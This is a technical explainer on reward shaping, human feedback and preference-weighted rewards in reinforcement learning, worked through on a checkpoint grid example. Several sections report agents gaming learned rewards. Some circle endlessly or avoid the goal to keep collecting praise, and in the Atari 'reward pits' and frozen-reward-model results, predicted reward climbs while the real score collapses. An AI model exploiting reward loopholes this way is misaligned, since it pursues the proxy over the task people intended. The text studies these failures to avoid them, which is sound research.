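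The same result appears in the Q-values. The bonus lowers the best achievable Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of bonus for moving between states preserves the best policy in every environment, although others can do so in particular environments.

The condition on the final state is easy to overlook when a time limit ends the episode. Suppose the checkpoint has potential μ, every other cell has potential 0, and episodes stop after 21 moves. An agent that is on the checkpoint when time runs out keeps 0.9²¹μ, or 0.109μ. If μ is above about 4.4, the agent gains more by waiting there than by going to the goal. Setting the potential to zero at the time limit too fixes this.

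Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared an agent that receives the bonus with one that does not but whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two agents make identical updates and, under nearly all common rules for choosing actions, choose actions with the same probabilities. The potential is therefore a first guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects. A bad guess can still make learning very slow. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence doesn't automatically extend to agents that use neural networks.

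On a simulated humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping rewards. But they were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them, which is useful when the designer doesn't know the right scale in advance.

### Why a potential cannot express a requirement

The guarantee that protects the task from a bad hint also makes a potential useless for getting the agent to visit the checkpoint. If the checkpoint again has potential μ and every other cell has potential 0, entering the checkpoint on the fifth move earns 0.9μ, which is worth 0.9⁵μ from the start. Leaving on the sixth move costs μ, which is also worth 0.9⁵μ from the start. The two cancel, so the route through the checkpoint is still worth 0.387 and the direct route 0.478. A fully trained agent therefore takes the direct route,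 even if μ is one million.

A designer can still use a potential alongside a requirement, provided the requirement is part of the task. Klassen's slides describe an experiment of this kind, in which an agent must collect four numbered markers in order and then go to the goal. The state keeps track of how many it has collected. If t is an estimate of the moves needed to reach the goal directly from the start, and n is the number of markers collected, the potential is

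Φ = −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t

The potential rises from −0.9t with no markers to −0.1t with all four, so the agent earns a bonus for collecting each marker. Bahrpeyma classifies potentials that depend on the stage of a reward machine as fixed potentials over the enlarged state, so the guarantee still holds. On the grid, the flag and λ would make visiting the checkpoint worthwhile, and a potential could guide the agent there first and then to the goal.

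### Advice that fades out

People rarely think in potentials and are more likely to say "go right or down", which amounts to a reward for certain actions. An earlier method, dynamic potential-based advice, tried to convert any such reward into a potential while the agent was learning. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this method's guarantee was wrong, because the proof corrected the agent's choices using the initial potential, which was zero, instead of the current one.

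The error appeared in a test on a two-by-two grid, where the advice rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. Correcting the formula fixed this, but an agent using the corrected formula learned more slowly from good advice than an agent with no advice.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one set of Q-values from the task reward and a second set, A, from the advice. It then picks the action with the highest

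Q(s,a) + ξA(s,a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the advice has no influence, and the agent can converge to the best policy for the task. In the tests, PIES recovered from the bad advice on the small grid. With good advice it learned faster than an unadvised agent, both on a 20-by-20 grid and in balancing a pole on a cart.

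These results depend partly on fading the advice at the right speed. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues faded the bad advice over 5 episodes and the good advice over 50, because those settings worked best. A designer who does not know whether the advice is good cannot choose the speed this way. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this by having the agent learn from its rewards whether to follow the advice or its own policy in each episode or step.

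Fading works for a hint but not for a requirement. An agent advised to "visit the checkpoint" may go there early in training, but it takes the direct route once ξ reaches zero.

### Feedback that only steers exploration

Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), by Torne and colleagues, keeps human feedback out of the agent's objective. A person sees two states the agent has reached and says which is closer to the goal. These answers train a model to estimate the distance to the goal. The agent then returns to a state it has already visited, favouring those with a low estimated distance, and explores at random from there.

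The policy learns separately, using the routes the agent took. The method treats whatever state a route reached as if it had been the goal, and the actions along the way as an example of how to get there. Human answers affect which examples the agent collects, but they are not a reward, so the agent gains nothing by circling a state that people liked. This also keeps the agent from staying at a preferred checkpoint that it finds before it has ever reached the goal.

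In six simulated tasks where a program gave the answers, HuGE eventually did as well as a version that always chose the best state to explore from. It outperformed a method that turned the same kind of feedback into a reward. Adding noise to the answers slowed learning, but the agent still found a solution. The researchers also collected 2,678 answers from 109 people in 13 countries for a simulated kitchen task, and the agent did better with these than with the program's answers. A real robot that had first seen five demonstrations learned to pick up and place an object from about 130 answers over 20 hours.

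In HuGE, people only judge which state is closer to the goal, so they can't express a preference about the route. A designer could build such a preference into the goal by adding a flag to the state that records whether the agent has visited a checkpoint. The target could then be the state in which the agent is at the goal and has visited the checkpoint.

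## Collecting feedback and turning it into a preference signal

Writing a flag or a potential function requires knowing how the agent represents states and rewards. The person with the preference often doesn't know this and can only react to what the agent does. A program then has to infer the preference from those reactions. If it infers wrongly, it can reward the agent for circling back to a place the person wanted it to visit once.

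### Four forms of feedback

A person can give feedback on single moves, a whole episode, or a pair of short clips, or can intervene while the agent is acting. Interpreting each form of feedback requires an assumption about what the person means.

| Form | What the person does | What the program usually assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Presses "good" or "bad" while the agent moves | The last action or two deserved it |
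| Score | Gives one number to a whole episode | The number measures how well the episode met the preference |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two clips | The chosen clip contains more reward |
| Intervention | Blocks an action | That action is unacceptable in that state |

Approval gives the most detail, but Palattuparambil and colleagues consider judging every action unintuitive and tiring, so they ask for scores instead. Comparisons only require the person to recognise the better outcome, but they are slow. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) puts the yield at a few hundred bits of information per person per hour.

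Interventions suit preferences about what an agent should never do. Ibarz and colleagues mention that Saunders and colleagues (2018) used human feedback to block unsafe actions, not to learn a policy. Blocking an action doesn't show which of the permitted actions the person likes best, so it can keep an agent out of a storage area but cannot send it to a checkpoint.

### What one press of "good" can mean

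Suppose the agent on the grid steps onto the checkpoint and the person presses "good". Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, distinguish three possible meanings:

- Reward feedback rates the move itself, so the same move deserves the same praise every time.
- Policy feedback marks the action as the one the person would have chosen in that state.
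- Advantage feedback marks the action as better than the agent's recent behaviour.

The difference matters once the agent has learned to visit the checkpoint. Someone who gives advantage feedback praises the first visit but has little reason to praise the tenth, because the agent now visits routinely. A program that stored the first praise as a fixed reward would keep rewarding visits after the person had stopped praising them. According to Shah and colleagues, behavioural evidence suggests that people don't typically give reward feedback.

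The E-COACH learning algorithm has a convergence proof for all three kinds of feedback. For policy feedback, the person gives 1 for the right action and 0 for any other, and the proof assumes that an ideal agent receives 1 at every step forever. This is impossible if the episode ends at the goal. In the cell next to the goal, the right move yields 1 and ends the episode, whereas repeatedly stepping away and back yields 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, with a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 4.74 at γ = 0.9. An agent that maximises this feedback avoids the goal whenever γ is above about 0.62.

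If the person also gave −1 for every wrong move, the loop would be worth −0.53 and the agent would finish. The outcome therefore depends on whether people criticise as readily as they praise.

### People praise more than they criticise

Knox and Stone's 2012 paper on positive circuits discusses earlier experiments in which 46 people trained agents either to play Tetris or to solve mountain car, a task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Of the trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines in a game, yet their trainers gave more positive reward than negative.

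Knox and Stone then fitted a model to the feedback of each of the 19 mountain-car trainers. Each model predicts the reward that trainer would give for any action in any state. New agents learned from these models for 4,000 episodes at each of 15 discount factors. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal or after 400 steps.

At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, with the agent using all 400 steps in each of the last 500 episodes. At γ = 0.99, 18 did. Knox and Stone watched the agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and all five went in circles. The agents had learned their objective well, since for every model the agent at γ = 1 collected more predicted human reward per episode than the agent at γ = 0. Many reached the goal early in training but stopped doing so as they learned more.

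The trainers in that experiment taught an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have treated a far-sighted agent differently. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online trained agents live in a 30-cell grid world, where the shortest path to the goal took 19 moves. They pressed one key to reward the agent and another to punish it. Each agent had a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Training stopped after the agent reached the goal five times or took 300 steps.

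Performance worsened steadily as γ rose. With only 7 to 10 people per group, the gap between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 could have been due to chance, but the gap between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was far too large to be. After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit.

Some trainers seem to have adapted to their agent. At γ = 0 all trainers gave mostly positive reward, while at 0.99 and above most gave mostly negative reward. One trainer at γ = 0.9 reported that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." But half of the people who gave mostly negative reward still created a positive circuit, a loop whose total reward is positive. Even one such loop is enough for a far-sighted agent to exploit.

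### Making the agent short-sighted

Knox and Stone's remedy is to discount future reward heavily by using a low γ. At γ = 0, the agent takes the action that the model predicts the person will reward most at that moment, so rewards from later laps of a circuit don't affect its choice. Earlier researchers had already discounted human reward unusually heavily, but no one had remarked on the pattern. Most had used a γ between 0.7 and 0.9, and TAMER, the system that Knox and Stone used to fit their reward models, uses 0. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted five milliseconds, so it discounted a reward one second away to 13% of its value.

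The drawback of a short-sighted agent is that the person has to teach it every move. It learns what to do in each state but not what the goal is, so it cannot discover a better route than the one its trainer has in mind or find a way round an obstacle that appears later.

Heavy discounting is also hard to combine with a task reward. On the checkpoint grid at γ = 0, reaching the goal has no value until the agent is next to it. If a designer adds the two rewards, they must share one discount factor, and the task needs a high one.

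### Letting the task continue after the goal

A far-sighted agent avoids the goal because reaching it ends the praise. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, removed that incentive by making the grid world a continuing task, in which an agent that reached the goal went straight back to the start and could keep earning reward. When the task has no end, a trainer's general tendency to praise no longer affects which policy is best.

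With 20 to 23 people at each discount factor (γ), agents now did about equally well at every γ below 1, and the group at 0.99 had the highest share of full successes. The far-sighted agents had also learned about the goal itself. Of the 19 successful agents at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten test cells off the usual path. When the researchers blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found another route, while none of the agents with a γ below 0.9 did.

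These agents could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone also tried an algorithm that mostly updates states near the agent, as many practical ones do. With this algorithm, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that praise raised the value of the cells around the agent while distant cells kept their initial value of zero, so the agent preferred to stay where it had already been.

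In another version of the grid world, a pit was closer to the start than the goal was, and falling into it also ended the episode. Here the algorithm with local updates reached the goal more often than the one that updated every cell. Knox and Stone attribute this to a weaker optimiser being less likely to find the positive circuits in a flawed reward. They recommend short-sighted agents for current applications and leave far-sighted learning in continuing tasks to further research.

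Making the task continuing fixes praise that is too generous everywhere, but it doesn't fix a reward that is high in one place. If the agent on the checkpoint grid returns to the start whenever it reaches the goal, it can collect the goal reward repeatedly, as well as the checkpoint reward. At γ = 0.9, this raises the value of λ at which the agent's behavior switches from 0.139 to 0.243. The agent still ignores the checkpoint when λ is below that value and still circles when λ is above it.

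### Spreading one score over many steps

A person who scores a whole episode doesn't have to judge each move, but the score doesn't show which moves contributed to it. Palattuparambil and colleagues address this with RUDDER, a method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019. RUDDER uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps.

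After each state and action, the network predicts the final score of the episode. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction:

reward for step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1

Suppose the person gives a score of 1 to the trip that visits the checkpoint and then the goal. The network might predict 0.5 after the fourth move, when the agent is directly below the checkpoint, and 1 after the fifth, when the agent enters it. The fifth move then gets a reward of 0.5, the first four moves together get the other 0.5, and the five moves to the goal get nothing. The step rewards always add up to the final prediction because the intermediate predictions cancel, as potentials do.

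Training mainly reduces the error in the last prediction. Two other loss terms, each with a tenth of the weight, train the network to predict the final score at every step and its own output three steps ahead. Without them, its prediction could stay unchanged until the end of the episode, and the last step would get all the credit. Palattuparambil and colleagues trained the network on 2,000 scored trajectories left over from training the task policy. For the video game Pong, where an episode can last 1,000 steps, they scored 50-step segments instead of whole episodes.

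### A score that counts visits asks for repetition

RUDDER can only learn preferences that the scores reflect. In these experiments, a program stood in for the person and scored each trajectory by the number of times it met the preference. This suits the driver who likes the third lane, but not someone who wants the agent to visit a checkpoint only once, because repeat visits raise the score.

On the grid, with 20 moves per episode, the trip the person wants scores 1 and circling until time runs out scores 8. A network that learned these scores perfectly would rank circling far above the requested trip. The feedback therefore favoured repetition even before it was combined with the task, which explains why the agent trained on the preference alone kept returning to the preferred region.

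A better score for a checkpoint would be 1 for any trip with at least one visit and 0 for the rest. Because an LSTM remembers earlier steps, its prediction could rise at the first visit and stay level at later ones. It could then learn to distinguish first visits from later ones from the scores alone, without a designer adding a flag. Palattuparambil and colleagues did not test such a score.

Their simulated person also made no mistakes. They warn that real people get tired and may score an episode higher or lower depending on the quality of the one before it. In an initial investigation, the method performed worse with fewer scored trajectories.

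### The Bradley-Terry model

Comparisons do not require a consistent numerical scale, because the person only says which of two clips is better. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, each clip showed 25 steps of an Atari video game, about 1.7 seconds. The person could choose one clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not be compared, in which case the pair was discarded.

A neural network called the reward model then learns to assign a reward to each moment of play. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. If R_A and R_B are the total predicted rewards of clips A and B, the probability that the person prefers A is

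P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R_A − R_B)))

When the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the person's choices as closely as possible.

Only the difference between the totals enters the formula, so the learned reward has no natural zero. If both clips have 25 steps, adding or subtracting 0.2 at every step shifts both totals by 5 and changes no prediction, so the person's comparisons fit either version equally well. But the shift can change the best behavior for an agent that can end the episode by reaching a goal. On the grid, where the only other reward is 1 at the goal, adding 0.2 per move makes the direct route worth 1.62 and wandering forever worth 2. Subtracting 0.2 per move makes them worth −0.66 and −2, so the agent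 hurries to the goal.

The learned reward has no natural scale relative to the task. Multiplying it by ten leaves the order of all clips unchanged and only makes the predicted choices more certain. The size of the reward therefore reflects how consistently the person chooses, not how much task reward they would give up. Suppose two clips differ only in that the agent enters the checkpoint in one of them. If the person picks that clip 73% of the time, the learned reward for entering is 1, and if they pick it 95% of the time, it is about 3. If they always pick it, the fit keeps improving as the reward grows, so only other limits built into the training stop the reward from growing.

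Adding this raw reward to the task reward would work very badly on the grid. The switching point of 0.1385 corresponds to choosing the checkpoint clip only 53.5% of the time, and if a person chose it more often than that, the agent would circle forever.

Designers rescale the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues normalized theirs every 100,000 steps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across the clips people had judged, choosing 0.05 because it worked well in training. Palattuparambil and colleagues scaled their step rewards to lie between −1 and 1 before mixing them equally with the task reward. Such choices keep training stable, but they also set how much the person's preferences count relative to the task, without asking the person. To learn that weighting from comparisons, a program would have to show whole trips, so that the person could weigh a visit to the checkpoint against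 a later arrival.

A single comparison also doesn't show how much better one clip is than the other. Ibarz and colleagues note that a clip worth 10 loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. This contributed to a failure in the submarine game Seaquest, where the agent should rescue divers and bring them to the surface but never learned to surface. The learned reward did not reflect how much more this was worth than shooting enemies. The researchers had also hidden the ends of episodes from the agent and replaced them with a small penalty, which was outweighed by the reward from extra time spent shooting.

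### Reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. In most runs, a program with access to the score made the comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. In others, human contractors made them, told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. Human feedback gave better results than the program's in one game, similar results in most, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

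Random mistakes explain part of this, since the contractors mislabelled between 5% and 10% of the pairs. But they also tried to be helpful by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

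These people were hinting at how to reach a good score, and the reward model learned the hints as part of the objective. A preference for clips that head towards a checkpoint can go wrong in the same way, whether or not the person cares about the checkpoint itself.

### Feedback that stops too early

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when the feedback ends before the agent has finished learning. They froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted reward kept climbing while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model.

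Persistent reward hacking appeared only when the reward model was frozen. When feedback continued throughout training, performance sometimes dropped temporarily. As soon as an agent began to exploit a loophole, clips of that behaviour came up for comparison, and the next round of training corrected the reward model.

Methods that collect feedback once, on stored trajectories, lack this protection. Palattuparambil and colleagues score episodes from the task policy's training, which avoids further interaction with the environment. But the person never sees the personalised agent's behaviour, so they cannot give a low score to an agent that circles.

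Continued feedback helps only if the reward model can represent the correction. The reward model used for Atari takes only the last four frames of the game as input, so it would need a flag marking earlier visits, or a memory of them, to distinguish a first visit to a checkpoint from a tenth that looks the same.

### Getting people to answer as the model assumes

The Bradley-Terry formula above assumes that people choose the clip with the larger total reward, called the *partial return*. They may instead be judging the agent's decisions. Suppose two clips start on the checkpoint and last four moves. In clip A, the agent steps down and back up twice, entering the checkpoint two more times. In clip B, it heads for the goal but does not reach it. With a reward of λ per visit, A has a partial return of 2λ and B has 0, yet someone who wanted one visit would choose B. A program that used the formula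 to learn rewards from this choice would assign reward to the cells on the way to the goal, which could create new positive circuits.

An alternative model assumes that people choose the clip with less *regret*. The regret of an action is the value of the best available action minus the value of the one taken, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its actions. Once the agent has made its visit, every move in B is the best one, so B has a regret of 0. In A, each step back up has a regret of 0.729 − 0.590 = 0.139. The model therefore predicts that people will choose B.

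In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of influencing people to choose as a given preference model assumes. Researchers usually look instead for the model that best describes how people choose. Participants first learned the rules and rewards of a game in which a vehicle makes deliveries on a grid, then compared pairs of short paths.

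| Intervention | People per group | Did answers move towards the intended model? |
|---|---|---|
| Show each path's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes, for both |
| Teach people to calculate one of them | 10 | Yes, for both |
| Change the wording of the question | 9 | Slightly, and clearly only for partial return |

Showing the numbers is only a proof of concept, because it requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. Teaching is more practical, but its effect did not always carry over to a different game. People taught partial return in the delivery game still applied it when they judged paths in another game, but those taught regret answered no differently from people who had no lesson. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret had tired the group taught regret.

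Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret, which path reflected "better decision-making". Both versions produced reward functions that led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the neutral question did. In a version of the game with random tunnels, however, a question designed to encourage a third model significantly shifted people's answers towards regret instead.

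In the second game, the answers of people with no special training matched regret more closely than the answers of people trained in partial return matched partial return. For a preference such as the checkpoint, it may therefore be easier to ask about decisions and interpret the answers as regret. However, regret takes more computation, because the program must estimate the best possible behaviour under each reward function it considers, whereas partial return only requires adding up the rewards in a clip.

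## Adding the preference to the reward and choosing its weight

In most of the grid examples, the agent trained on the task reward plus λ times the preference reward. This weighted sum gives the agent one number per step, so any ordinary learning algorithm can train it. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the weighted sum as the most common way to merge several objectives into one. The drawback is that enough of one reward can make up for any loss of the other. The agent earns the preference reward whether or not it completes the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same weakness in rewards for language models.

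### What a weight can and cannot select

With the checkpoint at (4,1), visiting it once was never the single best plan; it only tied with every other plan at the switching weight. Suppose we add a third row to the grid and move the checkpoint up to (4,2). The checkpoint is now six moves from the start and six from the goal, so the trip through it takes 12 moves, four more than the direct route. The discount factor stays at 0.9. The table lists what each plan earns from each of the two objectives before weighting by λ.

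| Plan | Preference value | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0 | 0.9⁷ = 0.478 |
| One visit, then the goal | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 | 0.9¹¹ = 0.314 |
| Two visits, then the goal | 1.069 | 0.9¹³ = 0.254 |
| Circling forever | 0.590 / 0.19 = 3.108 | 0 |

In the plot below, D is the direct route, V is one visit and L is circling. The dots mark the straight line from D to L.

```
task value
0.48 |D
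0.42 |    .
0.36 |        .
0.30 |      V     .
0.24 |               .
0.18 |                   .
0.12 |                       .
0.06 |                           .
0.00 |                               L
      0     0.59                     3.11
                preference value
```

Plans with the same total reward lie on a straight line in this picture, and λ sets how steeply that line falls. The best plan for a given λ is the last point the line touches as it slides up and to the right. This is D when λ is small and the line is nearly flat, and L when λ is large. The best plan changes at λ = 0.478 / 3.108 = 0.154, where the line touches both points.

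V is never the last point because it lies below the dotted line. At a preference value of 0.590, the line is at 0.387 and V is at 0.314. One visit beats the direct route only if λ is above 0.279, and it beats circling only if λ is below 0.125, so no λ satisfies both conditions. When the checkpoint was at (4,1), V lay exactly on the line, which is why all the plans tied.

A plan belongs to the *Pareto front* if no other plan does at least as well on both objectives and better on one. Among plans that involve no chance, V belongs to the front, since the direct route earns less from the preference and circling earns less from the task. But a weighted sum can select only plans on the front's outer edge, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the convex hull, so no λ selects a plan that lies in a dent between two others.

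Changing the preference term can remove the dent in the front. If a flag limits the checkpoint reward to the first visit, circling earns 0.590 from the preference and nothing from the task. Visiting once earns the same preference reward and more from the task, so circling is no longer on the front, and any λ above 0.279 produces one visit.

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, measured how much of a front a weighted sum can miss. In their first test, a simulated submarine loses a point for every step and finds more valuable treasure the farther it travels. The front has ten solutions and bends inwards. Shah and Jeewa trained agents with 11 weightings, in steps of 0.1, and found only the two solutions at the ends of the front.

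They also tried the Chebyshev method, which picks the plan whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. On the grid, the ideal point combines the best value for the preference, 3.108, with the best value for the task, 0.478. The plan with one visit falls short by 2.517 on the preference and 0.164 on the task. It beats every other deterministic plan when the task shortfall is weighted between about 11.2 and 18.9 times as heavily as the preference shortfall.

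In practice the method was less reliable. It found three of the submarine's ten solutions, and in a second environment with three objectives it found fewer solutions than the weighted sum did. Neither method found more than 14 distinct solutions there from 64 weightings. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs at once, found nine of the submarine's ten solutions. However, it stores values for every combination of state and action and could not handle the second environment.

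### Why random choices don't rescue the weighted sum

Weighted sums have a theoretical defence. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when an agent may choose actions at random, the achievable combinations of values form a convex set, so each point on the Pareto front can be recovered with some weight.

On the grid, an agent could choose randomly at the start, circling with probability 0.19 and otherwise going straight to the goal. It would average 0.590 from the preference and 0.387 from the task. These averages are better than the results of one visit, but the agent would never make the trip the person asked for. Such mixtures make more sense when a designer wants to keep an average within a limit.

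Setting a weight does not really select the mixture either. According to *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024), the corners of the shape are deterministic policies. Here the corners are D and L, and the mixtures tie with them only at λ = 0.154. An example in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that if the agent has to use a deterministic policy, weights can miss good options even in a one-step problem.

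### How much task reward a weight can cost

Wu and colleagues derive limits on the damage a given weight can do. In IncentRL, the preference term is a penalty. Each action has a distribution of outcomes, p, and the designer specifies a preferred distribution, q. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, which measures how far p departs from q and is zero when the two match. The penalty's weight, β, plays the same role as λ.

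If C_max is the largest divergence any action can have, then

lost task value ≤ βC_max / (1 − γ)

The proof has two steps. First, the agent's policy has the best combined total, so it must reduce penalties by at least as much as it reduces task reward. Second, penalties are at most βC_max per step for any policy, so their discounted total is at most βC_max / (1 − γ).

The same reasoning applies to the checkpoint, where the agent can collect at most λ per step. At λ = 0.154, the bound allows a loss of up to 1.54, over three times the 0.478 that the agent actually gives up when it starts circling. The bound also loosens as γ rises. With γ = 0.99 and C_max = 1, a weight of only 0.01 could in principle lead the agent to give up a goal worth 1.

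A second result is that the original policy is still the best one after the preference term is added if βC_max / (1 − γ) is smaller than the *action gap*, Δ. The action gap is the smallest difference, across all states, between the Q-values of the best action and the next best.

Along the direct route on the grid, the smallest gap is 0.091, at the start, where moving right is worth 0.478 and moving up 0.387. This gap guarantees the direct route for λ up to about 0.009, although the agent keeps to it until λ reaches 0.154. Away from the bottom row, most cells have two equally short ways to the goal, so there is no gap and the condition doesn't apply. There, even a tiny weight can determine which way the agent goes without reducing the task return.

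As β grows without limit, the agent chooses the policy with the most task reward among those that minimise its total penalty. This explains why very large penalties were harmless on the open grid while very large checkpoint rewards were not. Many routes avoid a forbidden cell completely, and the agent takes the shortest because it earns the most task reward. But only circling collects the maximum from a checkpoint that gives its reward on every visit, so the agent circles regardless of the task reward.

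In the paper's simplest example, the agent makes a single choice between two actions. The preferred distribution gives one outcome a probability of 3/4 and the other 1/4. The first action matches this distribution exactly and earns no task reward, so its total is 0. The second earns a reward of 1 but always leads to the less preferred outcome, which gives it a divergence of log 4, or about 1.386, and a total of 1 − 1.386β. The agent therefore chooses the first action once β exceeds 1/log 4, or about 0.721.

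| β | Action chosen | Task return | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Earns the task reward | 1 | 0.653 |
| 0.50 | Earns the task reward | 1 | 0.307 |
| 0.75 | Matches the preference | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | Matches the preference | 0 | 0 |

Weights between 0 and 0.72 have no effect on the agent's behaviour, but above 0.72 the agent loses all of the task return. The combined total falls smoothly as the weight rises, so it can't be used to anticipate the switch. As on the grid, the weight at which behaviour switches grows in proportion to the task reward.

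### A small weight that helped

Wu and colleagues also tested a small weight on MiniGrid DoorKey-8x8, a grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After two million training steps, agents trained with β = 0.01 succeeded in 98% of episodes, compared with 90.5% for agents trained without the penalty. Each figure is an average of only three training runs.

A separate search for a good weight drew candidates at random, trained a new agent with each, and moved the next round of candidates towards those that had succeeded. The average candidate fell from 0.106 in the first round to 0.045, 0.019 and 0.017 over the next three. With the default settings in the public code, the search would take 306 million training steps, compared with two million for a single agent.

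The code in these experiments calculates the penalty from the straight-line distance to the goal, not from anyone's preferences. The penalty gives the agent a hint about where to go, but the hint is sometimes misleading because the agent may have to move away from the goal to get through the door. The penalty is about 2.76 at the goal and approaches 6.91 far away, so every step is penalized and the agent gains by finishing quickly. A constant penalty per step might have worked just as well.

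Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and have designed a comparison of six rewards to separate the possible causes, but have not yet run it. They also note that their theory assumes a fixed penalty and an agent that finds the best policy exactly, so it does not cover neural networks or weights that change during training.

### Equal weights on a map, a motorway and a game of Pong

Palattuparambil and colleagues compared their method with a weighted sum of two rewards, one multiplied by α and the other by 1 − α. They set α to 0.5 in the main experiments. To train a new agent on the weighted sum, they recalculated the rewards of stored moves.

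On the navigation map, this produced the agent mentioned earlier, which spent 9.575 of its 20 steps in the preferred region and scored 0.000. When the person wanted the agent to visit one region and avoid another, it reached the target in 40% of episodes but spent only 0.19 steps in the region it was supposed to visit.

In Pong, where the person favoured certain paddle positions, the agent trained on the mixed reward again scored zero. It held those positions 42% of the time, compared with 90% for an agent trained on the preference alone. This may be partly because the agent learned from stored moves and could not try out the new reward for itself.

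The researchers varied α in the motorway experiment. The table shows the results, out of 50 steps, for a driver who likes the third lane and for one who dislikes the first.

| α | Steps in liked lane | Score | Steps in disliked lane | Crashes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 10.90 | 40.25 | 10.59 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 9.64 | 37.58 | 16.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 11.58 | 38.14 | 5.80 | 0.14 |
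| 0.7 | 23.74 | 38.42 | 2.75 | 0.47 |

The score column belongs to the driver who likes the third lane, and the crash column to the one who dislikes the first.

The paper's appendices are inconsistent about which objective α multiplies. In the formula, α multiplies the task reward, but Palattuparambil and colleagues describe a higher α as moving the agent towards the person's preference, and the numbers fit their description. The inconsistency doesn't matter at 0.5, but anyone reusing the 0.7 setting needs to know which objective α multiplies.

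For the driver who likes the third lane, a weight of 0.7 was a good compromise because the agent spent twice as long there and lost little of its score. The motorway task rewards speed at every step and has no goal that ends the episode, so time in the third lane does not delay reaching one. For the driver who dislikes the first lane, the same weight led to a crash in almost half of the episodes. Equal weights, which let the preference override the task on the navigation map, barely changed how long the agent spent in the liked lane.

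### Checking weights against people's choices

Even experts find weights hard to set by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The participants watched 15 pairs of clips, and an expert had marked the better landing in each pair.

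All 11 participants could see the total reward that their weights gave each clip. Six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient, a score from −1 to 1 for how well the weights reproduced the expert's choices. Agents trained with those six participants' final weights landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The process was still slow, as participants who saw the score made an average of 44 adjustments and those who didn't made 50.

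The coefficient is useful because computing it requires no training run. Leaving ties aside, it is the number of pairs the reward ranks correctly minus the number it ranks wrongly, divided by the total. Suppose the person at the (4,2) checkpoint prefers one visit over both the direct route and circling. A λ below 0.125 ranks one visit above circling but not above the direct route, and a λ above 0.279 ranks it above the direct route but not above circling, so both score 0. In between, both comparisons are wrong and the score is −1. The designer therefore learns, before training any agent, that no weight satisfies both preferences. With the flag, any λ above 0.279 scores 1.

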